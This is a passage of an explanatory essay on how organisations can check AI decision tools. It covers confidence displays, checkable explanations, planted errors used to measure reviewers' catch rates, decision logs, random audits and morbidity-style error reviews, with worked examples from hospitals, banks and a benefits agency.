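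The doctors may have checked the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may just have deferred to the traffic light, in which case they were still relying on a machine, though one with more information. The three other models could probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake that language models tend to share. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and a doctor might check less than she would have without the light.

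Studies of other tasks give mixed evidence on whether showing a system's confidence helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, confidence information did not make people more accurate or faster. The paper suggests that it may matter more when people are also doing another task, as they were in some earlier experiments where it helped.

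### Explanations that people can check

Explanations have also had mixed results, reducing over-reliance in some studies cited by Vicente and Matute and increasing it in others. According to Kokje and colleagues, one reason for the increase is that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. The paper suggests that too much text can make the essential points hard to find.

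The vehicle experiment had a better result, with people using the automation more accurately when its display was more transparent. The paper suggests that transparency may be especially useful when people have little time, because it lets them verify advice efficiently. An explanation that makes advice easier to check also makes checking worthwhile in more cases.

For example, the software that refused the cleaner her heating allowance could have shown the clerk that her payroll record listed nothing for February and €2,600 for March. The clerk would probably have suspected late wages within seconds. If the software had instead shown that recent income contributed 61 per cent of the score, the explanation might have been accurate, but the clerk would have had nothing to compare it with.

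People may skip a check even when it is easy. Legal citations are easy to look up, but lawyers have still filed invented ones.

### Testing the checkers

An organisation can also test whether its reviewers catch errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes mixing known errors into real cases and measuring the share that reviewers catch. The paper also proposes deciding in advance when the machine must leave a decision to a person. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests the same catch rate as a research measure, along with time spent checking. These proposals come without a trial showing that planted errors improve decisions. Some airport baggage scanners already use a similar test, inserting fake images of weapons to check whether the people watching the screen notice them.

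Errors planted to test reviewers need to resemble real ones, because reviewers catch obvious mistakes, such as the swapped digits in Beck's experiment, much more easily than subtle ones. The organisation also has to correct every planted error before it affects anyone.

Testing a whole office gives a more reliable result than testing one person. If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If an office catches 120 of 200, the plausible range is about 53 to 67 per cent. The office's result is precise enough to compare two ways of working, but a manager who disciplined individual clerks over 20 cases would often be punishing them for bad luck.

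A bank clerk who has no time to check files may not check them even if some contain planted errors. Suppose 2 per cent of files contain one, she catches 60 per cent of those in the files she checks, and she values the effort of each check at €20. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if missing a planted error would cost her at least €1,700 or so. If the bank gives her paid time to check, and the effort of each check falls to €1, that threshold drops to about €83.

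A bank can also use the catch rate to decide how much time to allow for each file. Suppose clerks catch 30 per cent of planted errors in one minute, 60 per cent in four and 65 per cent in ten. If 2 per cent of real files contain an error that costs €5,000, the first three extra minutes save an average of €30 per file and the next six save €5. If a clerk's time costs €1 a minute, the bank should allow four minutes but not ten, because the last six minutes would cost €6 to save €5.

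### Records, audits and someone who can reverse the decision

Most override logs record only the results that someone changed. A hospital would learn more from recording doctors' answers before they see the AI's. Suppose 20 doctors each assess ten recordings a day. If they are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 96 per cent, they will disagree with it on about 45 of the 200 recordings. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, disagreements will rise to about 88. Each doctor would see an increase from about two to four disagreements a day, which could easily be chance, but the hospital could notice the problem within a day.

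Answering first could be worth the extra time even if it doesn't help the individual doctor. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit for the people in their trial, but they suggest hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions across many cases. They also think answering first may help doctors keep their skills.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes that regulators have experts audit a random sample of medical AI outputs instead of asking a doctor to supervise every one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He also wants developers to test how their systems perform with little supervision, because clinicians already have too much to do. Random audits would miss most individual mistakes, so patients would still need a way to report them.

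Finding an error helps only if someone can act on it. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health care organisations, recommends appointing qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. In Allegheny County, supervisors could approve an override, but it is unclear how much this helped screeners reject mistaken labels.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes connecting individual errors to changes in the system through reviews modelled on the meetings in which hospital doctors discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers would identify what exposed the problem, how the AI or the way people used it created a risk, how this affected the patient's care, and what correction to assign. In one example, an AI recommends an unsuitable drug, and the hospital adds an automatic check for drug interactions and a review by a pharmacist.

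A benefits agency could review the cleaner's refusal in the same way. The late wages exposed a flaw in the software, which wrongly treated one month's pay as regular income, and the clerk confirmed a score she could not check. A named official would then have to pay the cleaner, change how the software handles late wages and look for other claimants the agency had refused for the same reason. The agency could test this arrangement by introducing it in a random half of its offices and auditing refusals in all of them.
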